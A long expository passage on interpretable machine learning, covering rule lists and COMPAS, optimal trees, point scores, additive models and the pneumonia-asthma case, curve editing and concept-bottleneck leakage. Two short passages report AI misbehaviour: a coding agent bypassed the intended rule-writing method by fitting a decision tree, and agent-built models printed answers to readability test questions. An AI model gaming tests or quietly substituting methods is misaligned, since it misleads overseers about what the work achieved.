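None of these models is very accurate, since predicting "no rearrest" for everyone would have been right 54 percent of the time. The comparison is also limited because it reduces COMPAS's ten-point score to yes or no, which discards any information in the difference between a 5 and a 10. The rule lists were also trained on people from the same county as the test cases, whereas experts designed COMPAS for wider use. Even so, three facts about each person predicted rearrest in this county about as well as COMPAS, which has more than 130 questions.

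Both models wrongly predicted rearrest more often for black defendants than for white defendants. Differences in prior offences may explain this. The rule list uses only age, sex and prior offences, and black defendants in the data had 4.4 prior crimes on average, against 2.6 for white defendants. When the researchers let CORELS use race as well, none of the best lists included it. A defendant's lawyer could use the list to argue that prior offences should count for less, because they partly reflect where police patrol. That argument is harder to make about COMPAS because its weights are secret.

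### Optimal trees

A rule list is a lopsided tree in which each question either decides the case or leads to the next question. A full tree can have different questions on each side, so there are far more trees than lists of the same depth. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) presents a program called GOSDT that can find the best tree.

GOSDT breaks the problem into smaller ones. Once a question has divided a group of cases in two, the best tree for one half doesn't depend on the other half. If the program divides a group at all, the lowest objective it can reach is therefore

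best(group) = the minimum, over all questions, of best(left half) + best(right half)

The program compares this with the penalty for stopping there, which is λ plus the errors from giving everyone in the group the same prediction. Different orders of questions can lead to the same group. Asking about sex and then age leads to the same men under 21 as asking about age and then sex, so GOSDT solves that group once and reuses the answer. It also keeps a lower and an upper limit on the smallest penalty possible for each group. If the lower limit for one question is above the upper limit for another, the program drops the first question without fully solving the groups it creates. If a developer stops the search early, the program reports how far the current tree could be from the best one.

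Numerical features such as income make the search much larger, because every gap between two observed values is a possible threshold. Some earlier programs saved time by ignoring thresholds between neighbouring cases with the same outcome. Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset on which that shortcut lowered the best possible training accuracy from 93.5 to 92.2 percent. GOSDT can consider every threshold, but it works best with a small or medium number of features. A later version shortens the search by using guesses from a more complicated model, though a wrong guess can exclude the best tree. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) reports that, on the COMPAS data and a set of credit records, this version generally reached a given accuracy sooner than a commercial program for optimal trees.

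GOSDT can minimize measures other than the number of errors. For example, a hospital could count a missed illness ten times as much as a false alarm, and would probably get a different tree. Whoever sets that ratio makes a decision about patients that the finished tree doesn't show, so the hospital should publish the ratio with the tree.

### Whole-number point scores

A good point score must give accurate probabilities as well as correct answers. Programs that build one therefore usually minimize the logistic loss, which for each case is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9, 0.7 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01, so it is large when the model is confident and wrong.

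The simplest way to get whole numbers is to fit an ordinary weighted sum and round the weights. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) shows why this works badly. If the fitted weights are 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, rounding gives 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so half the features disappear and the largest weight becomes equal to the next two. Doubling the weights first gives 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0, which is closer to the original proportions. But a developer could choose any multiplier, and rounding each weight separately ignores how errors in one affect the others.

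RiskSLIM, an earlier program, searches directly for the best whole-number points. It minimizes the logistic loss plus a penalty for each feature used. Like CORELS, it divides the possible solutions into branches and discards those that cannot contain the best one. It is slow because, according to Liu and colleagues, the number of branches it must track grows exponentially with the number of features.

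Their own program, FasterRisk, gives up the proof of optimality to finish within minutes on a laptop. It works in three steps:

1. It builds up a model with decimal weights by adding one feature at a time, keeping the ten most promising versions at each stage.
2. It looks for other models that use different features and fit the data nearly as well. By default, their loss can be up to 30 percent above that of the first model.
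3. It multiplies each model's weights by about twenty different numbers in turn. For each, it rounds the weights one after another, choosing up or down so as to keep the loss low, and then keeps the best result.

Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how much the rounding in the third step can increase the loss. The program returns a collection of cards, so people who know the subject can choose between them. For instance, it produced two cards for estimating whether a breast lesion is malignant. One subtracts 2 points if the lesion is oval, while the other doesn't count oval shape but adds 1 point if the patient is 45 or older. Their test AUCs were 0.853 and 0.859, so a radiologist could reasonably pick the one that made more medical sense.

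### A lender's card

A made-up scorecard for a small lender shows how such a score works. The right-hand column gives the points for an applicant who missed a payment last year, uses 72 percent of her available credit and has worked for the same employer for six years. She has had credit for a decade and has two loans.

| Fact about the applicant | Points | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past year | +3 | +3 |
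| Uses over 60% of available credit | +2 | +2 |
| Under two years of credit history | +2 | 0 |
| More than three loans | +1 | 0 |
| Same employer for over two years | −1 | −1 |
| **Total (S)** | | **4** |

The lender converts the total into a risk of default with the formula

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(S − 4))

and prints the results on the card, so that nobody has to calculate them:

| S | 0 or less | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
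|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | under 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% or more |

The lender refuses anyone with 3 or more points. This applicant has 4 points and a risk of 50 percent, so the lender refuses her.

The loan applicant can check the decision in a minute. If the missed payment was a bank's mistake, her total should be 1, her risk is 5 percent and the lender should approve the loan. She can also see which changes would bring her total below 3. Rodríguez needed several other prisoners' score sheets to find evidence of an error in his own, and that evidence was less certain.

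The card separates the points from the cut-off, and she might want to dispute either. The points are predictions that the lender can defend with data. Each point multiplies the odds of default by about 2.7, so a missed payment multiplies them by about 20, and past loans should show whether that is right. The cut-off of 3 is a business decision about how much risk to accept. A lender that refused people only at 4 or more would use the same predictions and approve more loans.

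### Rules written by language models

Language models can now write rules of this kind. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a program built by changing one part of SLIPPER, a rule learner from 1999. Both use boosting, which adds rules in rounds and focuses each round on the cases that earlier rules have not explained.

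In each round, CLIPPER draws up to 100 training cases, favouring those with the most weight, and sends them to a language model. The model writes one rule as a few lines of code, such as "predict an income over $50,000 if the person is married, has at least a bachelor's degree, works 40 hours or more a week and is at least 30". A conventional program then tests the rule on all the training cases. It adds up the weight of the cases that the rule catches correctly (p) and wrongly (q), and gives the rule a strength of

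α = ½ × ln((p + ε) / (q + ε))

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The income rule had p = 0.141 and q = 0.016, which gives a strength of about 1.04. If the rule is good enough, the program keeps it, lowers the weight of the cases it got right and raises the weight of those it got wrong. In SLIPPER, a mechanical search through possible conditions does the language model's job.

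The finished model takes a starting value, adds the strength of each rule that fits the case, and predicts "yes" if the total is above zero. This makes it a point score with decimals, in which each item is a rule. No language model runs at this stage, so an auditor can inspect and run the rules without one.

Kumar and colleagues tested both programs on tasks that included rearrest, credit and customer data. With 1,200 training cases, and both programs limited to samples of 100 in each round, the average error was 22.5 percent for CLIPPER and 23.4 percent for SLIPPER. SLIPPER doesn't need that limit, and its error fell to 22.0 percent when it used all the training cases. CLIPPER reached 21.7 percent when its prompt included the best single condition for each feature, as found by SLIPPER's search. With 2,000 cases, the unrestricted SLIPPER was slightly ahead again. CORELS, with λ at 0.01 and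 a limit of 10,000 search steps, had an error of 23.0 percent at 1,200 cases. The language model therefore helps most when data are scarce. The differences were small on tables of data and much larger on text, where SLIPPER can only check which words appear.

Part of the advantage comes from what the language model learned in training. When the researchers replaced variable names such as "age" and "marital status" with meaningless codes, CLIPPER's average error with 250 training cases rose from 22.7 to 23.8 percent. This knowledge can help a model ignore chance patterns. It could also lead the model to propose a stereotype that happens to fit the sample, though a reader can at least see the rule and object to it.

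Readers cannot tell from a rule how it was produced. Kumar and colleagues also gave the whole task to general coding agents, expecting them to write rules by studying the cases. In 10 of its 24 runs, the agent Sol instead installed standard machine-learning software, and in one of those runs it fitted a decision tree and copied out the branches as rules. After the researchers forbade this, Sol's average error rose from 20.7 to 22.9 percent. An applicant or a court can examine a rule's content and its results on new cases, which matter more to them than its origin.

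### Models designed for AI agents to read

Microsoft researchers have designed interpretable models for AI agents to read. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) reason that AI agents now do much data analysis, while the available interpretable models suit human readers. They had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite a model to improve its accuracy on 65 datasets and its score on a readability test. The test measured whether a language model that saw only the fitted model's printed description could answer questions about it, such as what it would predict for a given case or what input would produce a given output.

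Many of the new models did well on both. One called HingeEBM predicted almost as accurately as TabPFN, a leading black box, and the language model correctly answered 71 percent of the questions about HingeEBM, compared with 17 percent of those about TabPFN. Access to the new models also raised four AI agents' average scores on data analysis by 8 to 73 percent, as judged by another language model.

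It is unclear how much this helps human readers. Singh and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how well their tests measure readability for people. Some properties of the new models, such as a fixed limit on description length, should help anyone. But a language model may easily follow a page of coefficients that a loan applicant could not. The tests also do not check whether the features are fair or make sense.

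More seriously, some of the descriptions do not match the model that makes the predictions. HingeEBM prints a simplified equation but predicts with a more detailed model, so the equation is a post-hoc explanation and Rudin's dilemma applies to it. Some other models printed answers to the test questions in their descriptions, a form of cheating that the researchers discovered by using new questions. If people come to rely on AI agents to read models for them, they will also need a way to check the agent's reading, and a scorecard they can add up themselves provides one.

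### How readable models go wrong

A clear rule can still use a bad feature. In one of CORELS's lists for police stops, the first rule predicts a weapon if the officer gave "suspicious object" as the reason for the stop. That feature records an officer's judgement, and the data include only people whom the police chose to frisk or search, about 3 percent of whom had a weapon. The list therefore cannot show what would happen if officers stopped different people. The income rule from CLIPPER uses marital status, which American lenders are not allowed to hold against an applicant.

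Proxies are harder to notice. The lender's card doesn't mention age or nationality, but its two points for a short credit history will go mostly to young people and recent immigrants. Readers of the card can suspect this, but they need data on who gets the points to confirm it.

Simple models also depend on people entering the data correctly. The Public Safety Assessment, a published score for pretrial decisions, has only nine factors, yet Angelino and colleagues note that officials miscalculated it in serious criminal cases, which led to a lawsuit. Because the formula is published, people can prove such an error, but only if they check the calculation.

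Thresholds make the estimated risk jump suddenly. On the second breast-lesion card, the risk of malignancy for a patient with none of the listed shapes or margins rises from 35 percent at age 59 to 58 percent at age 60. On the lender's card, an applicant with four loans and no other points has a risk of 5 percent if he uses 60 percent of his credit. At 61 percent, his risk is 27 percent and the lender refuses him. The real risk almost certainly doesn't change so abruptly. Adding more bands makes each jump smaller, but it also makes the card longer.

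The rules can change when the training data change slightly. In the rearrest experiment, about seven of the ten training sets produced lists like the one above, while about three added a rule predicting rearrest for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. The prediction for a 24-year-old with two prior offences would therefore depend on which tenth of the records the researchers had set aside. When they allowed only age and prior offences as features, all ten training sets gave the same list, with similar accuracy. Smaller values of λ made the lists longer and less stable. Developers can run the same check before they adopt a model, and treat people whose prediction changes as borderline cases for a human to decide.

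A rule set can be too long to understand as a whole. The median size of CLIPPER's rule sets was between 4.5 and 13.5 rules, depending on the version and the amount of data, but one set had 74, and each rule can contain several conditions. Nobody could keep 74 rules in mind, although a person could still look up the few that apply to one case. Rule lists can also be misread, because each rule applies only to cases that the earlier rules have not settled. This hardly matters in the rearrest list, where the first three rules all predict rearrest and would give the same results in any order. But in another of the lists for police stops, the third rule predicts no weapon for stops on public housing property and the fourth predicts a weapon for stops in Manhattan. Someone who read only the fourth rule would get the wrong prediction for a stop at a Manhattan housing project.

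## Building additive models that show the effect of each factor

An additive model can avoid the sudden jumps of rule lists and point scores because it gives each feature a curve, which can rise gradually, level off or fall again. To calculate a prediction, a reader looks up one value on each curve and adds the values.

### The formula

An additive model with k features has the form

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

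Here y is the outcome, such as 1 if a patient dies and 0 if they survive. E[y] is its expected value, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability p of a yes. The x's are the features, each f is a curve for one feature, and b is a baseline. The link function g converts the probability to a scale that suits adding, usually the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value while p stays between 0 and 1. In an ordinary weighted sum every curve is a straight line, and on the lender's card every curve is a single step.

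*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an additive model that predicts a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10 percent. The age curve adds 0.35 for a patient of 86 and subtracts 0.27 for one under 50. A fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. For an 86-year-old with such a fever, if every other curve contributes zero, the total is −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, and the risk is 1 / (1 + e^0.85), or 30 percent.

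Some effects depend on two features at once. In the same data, the risk for patients without cancer rises with age, but among cancer patients the youngest are in the most danger, probably because they have had the disease since childhood. No age curve can express both patterns. The model therefore needs a term for the pair:

g(E[y]) = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The second sum covers only selected pairs of features, and a heat map can show each pair's effect. The pneumonia data have 46 features, which make 1,035 possible pairs, and the model uses ten of them.

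### How an explainable boosting machine learns its curves

The explainable boosting machine is a widely used additive model from Microsoft's free InterpretML software. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* and InterpretML's *Hyperparameters*, which lists the default settings, describe a procedure that works roughly as follows:

1. The program starts with flat curves, so that everyone gets the baseline risk.
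2. It takes the first feature and grows a tiny decision tree that uses only that feature to predict the remaining errors. The tree usually asks one question, such as whether the patient is over 70.
3. It adds a small fraction of the tree's correction to that feature's curve (1.5 percent by default for yes-or-no outcomes) and moves on to the next feature.
4. After the last feature it returns to the first. It continues, often for thousands of rounds, until its predictions stop improving on cases it has set aside.

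Each tree uses a single feature, so all the trees for age add up to a table with one number for each range of ages. The curve plots that table, so people can read it instead of the trees. Many black-box models also add up thousands of small trees, but their trees combine features, so they can't be reduced to one curve per feature.

Because each correction is small, the order of the features matters little. The program also repeats the training on 14 different samples of the data and averages the results. It uses the differences between those results to calculate each curve's error bars.

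According to lecture slides by Caruana (2020), the program adds pairs of factors after it has fitted the curves for single factors. It freezes those curves and calculates the errors that remain. A search method called FAST quickly ranks all the pairs by how well they match those errors. The developer decides how many pairs to keep, and the program fits them in rotation as before.

### The asthma patients

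In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict a pneumonia patient's risk of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

Another method in the project produced readable rules, and one rule gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death than other pneumonia patients. These patients did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Without that treatment, their risk would have been much higher than average. A hospital that relied on the rule would have sent them home without the care that lowered their risk.

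The researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they could not tell what else might need fixing. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment and so appeared safe. The researchers used logistic regression instead, because they could correct the asthma effect by changing one weight.

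Better test results would not have ruled out the problem, because the test records came from the same hospitals and contained the same pattern. London proposes testing opaque models in trials that measure patients' health. Such a trial might have exposed the problem, but only after some asthma patients had gone without the care they needed.

About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained additive models on one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. The AUC was 0.843 for logistic regression, 0.854 for an additive model without pairwise terms and 0.858 for one with ten pairwise terms. The neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so the additive models came close to them, but the two kinds of model may compare differently on other datasets.

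The new model also learned the asthma pattern, but its graph for asthma dropped below zero, where doctors could see it. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also dropped below zero. Nobody in the original project had noticed those two effects, and Caruana and colleagues suspect they have the same cause as the asthma pattern. The researchers therefore seem to have been right to be cautious about the neural networks.

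Another graph showed that no patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, because staff had entered normal rates as zero. If a nurse typed in a healthy rate of 80, the model would use a part of the curve that wasn't based on any data.

### Repairing a curve

An editor can set the asthma effect to zero or redraw it above zero. Setting it to zero gives asthma patients the same predicted risk as otherwise similar patients, which is probably still too low. Redrawing it requires a number that can't be estimated from the records, since they show mainly what happens to asthma patients who get intensive care.

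Removing asthma from the data before training would be a worse repair, because the model could then attach part of the effect to a related feature, such as wheezing, where it would be harder to recognize. The documentation for InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* similarly recommends waiting until after training to force a curve to rise steadily, because otherwise a correlated feature may compensate and hide the problem. It also warns that this edit leaves the pairwise terms unchanged, so an editor must check every heat map that includes the feature.

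Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, present GAM Changer, a program that lets people edit curves on a screen without writing code. Two physicians on the team used it on the pneumonia model and on a model that predicts which children will receive treatment for sepsis. Some of their edits were:

| Curve | Pattern | Edit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (sepsis) | Higher risk at 96°F than at 95°F | Draw a straight line from 95 to 96.5°F | No physiological explanation |
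| Temperature (sepsis) | Dip in risk at 103–104°F | Flatten | Doctors may have waited to see whether fever medicine worked |
| Blood pressure (sepsis) | Risk falls when pressure is very low | Hold the risk level | Few cases, and a missed illness is worse than a false alarm |
| Age (pneumonia) | Risk drops after 100 | Match slightly younger patients | Fear of denying care to the very old |
| Asthma (pneumonia) | Lowers risk | Set to zero | Effect of intensive care |

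The sepsis curve for breathing rate had a plateau at moderately fast rates. The physicians kept it instead of smoothing it into a straight line, because children with asthma or bronchiolitis often breathe that fast without having sepsis.

### When an edit is justified

GAM Changer shows how each edit affects accuracy on past cases. When the team raised the predicted risk for patients over 100, the model got only two more of the 5,000 sample cases wrong. But accuracy is a poor test of such edits. If the records contain a misleading treatment effect, removing it should make the model less accurate on those records. A prejudiced edit would lower accuracy too, so the editor needs a reason for the change that comes from outside the data.

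Seven data scientists who tried the program on a lending model disagreed about what counts as a good reason to edit it. The model gave applicants with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying than those with a little more. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because people without debts may have little experience with loans. Two of them raised the scores anyway. One expected other features, such as the number of open accounts, to capture inexperience, and the other did not want to penalize people for having no debt. A third was uncomfortable with changing the scores and would have asked finance experts first. Some lenders also edit strange curves because they must explain refusals to applicants by phone and would find those curves hard to defend.

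One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". For example, a loan officer who believes that people who change jobs often are unreliable could raise their risk in the model. On the screen, this edit would look just like the asthma correction. But the person who made the asthma correction can explain what distorted the records, and someone else can check whether hospitals really did send those patients to intensive care. The loan officer has only a belief about a group, which past loans may already contradict.

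The edit for patients over 100 falls in between. The drop in predicted risk could come from the small number of cases, or people who live that long may be hardier. The physicians chose to risk unnecessary admissions rather than missed care. A hospital can defend that choice if it states it openly, because the uncertainty is resolved in the patient's favor. When a lender raises an applicant's estimated risk on thin evidence, the applicant is worse off. The choice also depends on the illness. Wang and colleagues note that false alarms do more harm in prostate cancer screening, so an editor there might lower doubtful risk estimates.

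GAM Changer keeps a history of edits, where editors can record their reasons, and shows which groups an edit affects. The patients over 100, for instance, were disproportionately women. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these features cannot stop someone from deliberately adding a harmful bias. An auditor with access to the history can use it to decide which edits to examine.

### Correlated features

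When two features carry nearly the same information, the data cannot determine how to divide the effect between them. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal. Then for any function h,

f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) = [f₁(x₁) + h(x₁)] + [f₂(x₂) − h(x₂)]

If age and length of credit history were perfectly correlated, a model with a steep curve for age and a flat one for credit history could make the same predictions as a model with the reverse. Features are rarely perfectly correlated, but when the correlation is strong, very different curves can still give nearly the same predictions. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) makes the general point that correlated components have no unique additive explanation.

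The curves people see also depend on the training method. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found that different ways of training generalized additive models (GAMs) could produce equally accurate models with contradictory curves. They judged tree-based methods the most trustworthy, and found that models using very few features could miss patterns and be unfair to rare groups. In February 2024, an update to the InterpretML software changed its default training from pure rotation through the features to a mixture that includes "greedy" steps, and its developers warned that the curves might change.

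In *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) changed the training settings of an income model to reduce the gap between men and women in its predictions. Sex fell from the fourth most important feature to the tenth, while the AUC stayed at about 0.93. The lower ranking doesn't show that the model treats men and women more alike, because the records also include relationship status, and values such as "husband" and "wife" could carry much of the same information.

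A curve still shows exactly how its own model scored a person, such as when a lender's model subtracts points for an applicant's short credit history. But an equally accurate model might have subtracted them for her age, which would give her different grounds for a challenge. Developers can look for such cases by training several models in different ways and comparing their curves.

### Too many pairs to read

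Pairs usually improve accuracy, but each one adds a heat map to read. For yes-or-no outcomes, InterpretML now includes three pairs per feature by default, so a model with 100 features would have 300 heat maps. For numerical outcomes, according to InterpretML, 25 to 50 pairs per feature tend to predict best but would usually be too many to interpret. Some of the pairs may also be spurious. *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance* (Shree Charran R, 2023) describes models whose selected pairs contain redundant features or all include the same feature.

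Caruana and colleagues built a model of hospital readmission with more than 4,000 terms. That is far too many for anyone to study, so they sorted the terms by their effect on each patient's predicted risk. The top six for one patient were all drugs, mostly for cancer or the side effects of chemotherapy. Together they added about 1.5 points, which multiplies the predicted odds of readmission by more than four. A doctor can learn a lot from such a list, but won't notice a pattern like the asthma effect unless they happen to look at the right patient.

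A developer who wants only a few pairs must choose them well. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents TabDistill, a method that uses TabPFN, a large neural network trained in advance on artificial tables of data. TabDistill fits TabPFN to the data and uses a post-hoc method to find which groups of features jointly affect each prediction. It then passes the most frequent groups to an explainable boosting machine.

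Among nine methods for choosing one to eight groups, tested on 79 small datasets, TabDistill had an average rank of 3.5 for numerical outcomes and 3.1 for categories, compared with 4.6 and 3.8 for FAST (lower is better). The choice of method mattered most when the model could include only a few groups. TabDistill's choices were also more stable in a test on numerical outcomes. Of the groups it chose from 200 samples, 82 percent matched those it chose from 500, compared with 55 percent for FAST.

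Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations mostly doesn't apply here, because the opaque model only suggests which terms to include and the additive model makes the predictions. A bad suggestion can add a useless term, but it can't mislead the reader about how the model made a prediction. However, TabDistill allows groups of three features, which don't fit on a single heat map.

### Jagged curves

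Small trees produce stepped curves, and a reader often can't tell whether a step is real or due to chance. In the pneumonia model, the risk jumps at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement, with its changes in activity and insurance, might explain the first jump, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. The second jump could also be due to chance. The researchers tried smoother curves, but these were less accurate and missed details that were probably real.

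The effects of pairs of factors are harder to read than those of single factors, because their heat maps can have irregular contours and sharp local changes. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) limits each pair's effect to one smooth hill or valley. Its model of who survived the Titanic has three terms, each simple enough to describe in a sentence. The first raises the chance of survival for women in first class, the second lowers it for older passengers in third class, and the third raises it for women travelling without a spouse or siblings.

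On bicycle rental data, where pairs of factors matter a great deal, a BAM with 15 terms had an average error of 66.0. An explainable boosting machine's error was 99.8 without pairs and 49.4 with them, so BAM's simple shapes gave about two-thirds of the reduction in error that came from adding pairs. On most of the other five datasets, BAM was slightly less accurate than the boosting machine without pairs. Koike compares drawings of the models but reports no test of whether people understand BAM better.

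*FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) replaces each curve with a few rules, using at most one low and one high cut-off per numerical feature when the task is to predict a category. On a set of German credit records, its AUC was 0.775, against 0.792 for an explainable boosting machine without pairwise interactions. The rules are easy to state, but they bring back the sudden jumps of point scores. Zhao and Welsch also warn that the cut-offs are not diagnostic thresholds. One rule for advanced liver disease starts at a bilirubin level of 5.94, almost five times the top of the normal range, because the method is designed to find groups at unusually high risk. A patient well below that level could still be seriously ill.

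### A readable effect is not a causal one

The asthma graph accurately showed what the model computed, but a doctor who concluded from it that asthma protects people from pneumonia would have been wrong. An additive curve shows how the prediction changes with a feature when the other features stay the same, not what would happen to the patient if someone changed that feature. Caruana and colleagues admit that readable curves make it tempting to read them as causal.

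*A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* (Zapata Gonzalez, 2026) uses a simulated factory to show that an additive model can predict accurately and still mislead about cause and effect. In the factory, larger batches need more workers and more energy, but the number of workers does not itself affect energy use. The model still gave the number of workers a prominent curve, even though its predictions for new batches were off by only 0.2 percent. Its error was 10.2 percent when it was used to predict how much energy the factory would use if every batch had 300 units. A manager who trusted the curve might have cut staff to save energy without saving any.

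The causal version starts with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The program fits a separate additive model for each variable that has arrows pointing to it, using only that variable's direct causes. To answer a what-if question, it sets the batch size, predicts everything that batch size affects, and feeds those predictions into the model for energy. The error on the 300-unit question fell to 0.4 percent. The curves also became simpler because the model for energy no longer included workers or materials.

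The improvement was much smaller on four standard test datasets, where the error on what-if questions fell from 112 to 105 percent, still too large for most decisions. In every test, Zapata Gonzalez gave the program the correct diagram. A hospital or a bank would have to draw its own from expert knowledge or infer it from data, and could not fully verify it. But the diagram at least lets other people see and dispute the causal assumptions. In the pneumonia case, a doctor could have pointed out that the diagram needed an arrow from asthma to intensive care.

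## Building interpretable models for images and text

Additive models, rule lists and point scores are interpretable only if each feature means something by itself. A doctor can judge a curve for age because she knows what age is. A chest X-ray of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million features, none meaningful by itself, so an additive model would have a million curves that she couldn't interpret. The same pixel may show a rib in one patient and a lung in the next. Standing slightly to the left changes nearly every pixel but not the diagnosis.

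The meaning of a word depends on the words around it. A score that added a point for "chest pain" would add it both for a patient with "sudden chest pain" and for one who "denies chest pain".

Deep neural networks process images and text by combining raw inputs, layer by layer, into larger patterns such as edges, shapes and phrases. These patterns have no names, which makes the networks opaque. Developers who want an interpretable model for images or text usually keep the neural network and add a layer near the end that describes each case in terms people recognize. Some of these layers use parts of known examples, and others use named concepts.

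### Prototype networks

A prototype network classifies a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of known examples. Rudin's group at Duke built a well-known one that identifies birds, much as a birdwatcher does with a field guide. For a photograph of a sparrow, it can show the bird's throat beside a sparrow's throat from the training pictures, along with how many points the similarity added to the sparrow score.

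The calculation has four steps:

1. The layers of a neural network turn the picture into a grid, for instance of 7 by 7 squares, and describe each square with a list of numbers.
2. The program compares every square with every prototype, which is a list of the same kind. There may be ten prototypes for each species. For each prototype, it keeps the distance d to the closest square.
3. It converts that distance into a similarity, ln((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a very small number. If ε is 0.0001, a distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of 4.6, a distance of 1 gives 0.7 and a distance of 3 gives 0.1.
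4. For each species, it multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up. The species with the highest total is the prediction.

During training, the program replaces each prototype with the closest square from a real picture of the species it represents, so a prototype can always be traced to the picture it came from.

Anyone can check the final sum, but the first step is still a deep neural network, and it determines which squares count as alike. Someone who sees two throats side by side must guess whether they matched because of their colour, their streaks or the blur of the photograph. The numbers for a square can also depend on pixels well outside it, so the displayed square may not show the full reason for the match. The display is more useful for catching obvious mistakes. If a prototype for a seabird is actually a patch of water, a developer can see that and delete it.

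### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck is a layer that forces the prediction through concepts people can name. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trace the design to a paper by Koh and colleagues from 2020 and summarize it as

x → c → y

One network turns the input x, such as an X-ray, into values c for a list of concepts. A second model, which can be a simple weighted sum, turns those values into the answer y. Every training case needs labels for its concepts as well as for its answer, because each step has its own loss:

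total loss = loss on the answer + λ × loss on the concepts

A small λ allows the program to get some concepts wrong in exchange for better answers.

A made-up model for knee arthritis shows how a person can correct a concept. A clinic that uses the model refers patients with a total of 2 or more to a surgeon.

| Concept | Weight | Model's value | Contribution | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
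| Narrowed joint space | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Bone spurs | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Hardened bone | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Total** | | | **2.20** | **1.40** |

A radiologist looks at the X-ray, sees that the supposed spur is only a shadow, and sets the value for bone spurs to zero. The total falls to 1.4 and the clinic no longer refers the patient. An ordinary image classifier has no value for bone spurs, so the radiologist could only accept or reject its answer as a whole. Hattab proposes that users should be able to change one input and run the system again, and this design makes that practical for images.

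### When a concept carries more than its name

The correction works as expected only if the value for bone spurs carries information about bone spurs alone. That value is usually a probability, and the second model can use even small differences in it. Suppose an old machine takes blurry X-rays, and the network gives obvious spurs 0.8 in blurry images and 0.95 in sharp ones. If the hospital with the old machine treats sicker patients, a value of 0.8 also hints at severe disease, and the second model can learn to use this extra information, a problem researchers call leakage.

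*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer y, in bits. The first term is the uncertainty when someone knows only the yes-or-no concepts, c. The second is the uncertainty when they also know the model's exact values, ĉ.

In an extreme case, half of all patients have severe disease, and spurs are equally common in severe and mild cases. Knowing about the spurs then leaves one full bit of uncertainty. But suppose the network produces these values:

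| | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Spurs | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| No spurs | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The exact value fully reveals the answer, so the leakage is one bit. The network still looks perfect by ordinary standards because every value is on the correct side of 0.5. If a radiologist changed a 0.8 to 1 because she was certain about the spur, she would unknowingly erase the leaked information, and the answer could change for no medical reason.

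According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), leakage can occur when a concept's value carries extra information about the answer or about other concepts, and some designs also let information bypass the concepts through a side channel. The training method matters too. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three: training both steps together, training the second step on the first step's predicted concepts, and training the two separately, with the second learning from the true concept labels. When the steps are trained separately, the second cannot learn a hidden code.

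Experiments confirm that leakage is common and hard to measure. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) trained four kinds of concept model and calculated how much more each predicted concept revealed about the answer than the true concept did. The standard design scored 0.052, and two more elaborate designs scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore no evidence that the concepts affect the answer. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small gap between the two elaborate designs may be due to chance.

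Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested another leakage measure on artificial data. The measure followed the trends they expected, but its stability depended on the classifier they used to estimate the information, so scores from different studies may not be comparable. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for concept models, uses one fixed formula for leakage and also checks whether each true concept corresponds to one predicted concept or is spread over several.

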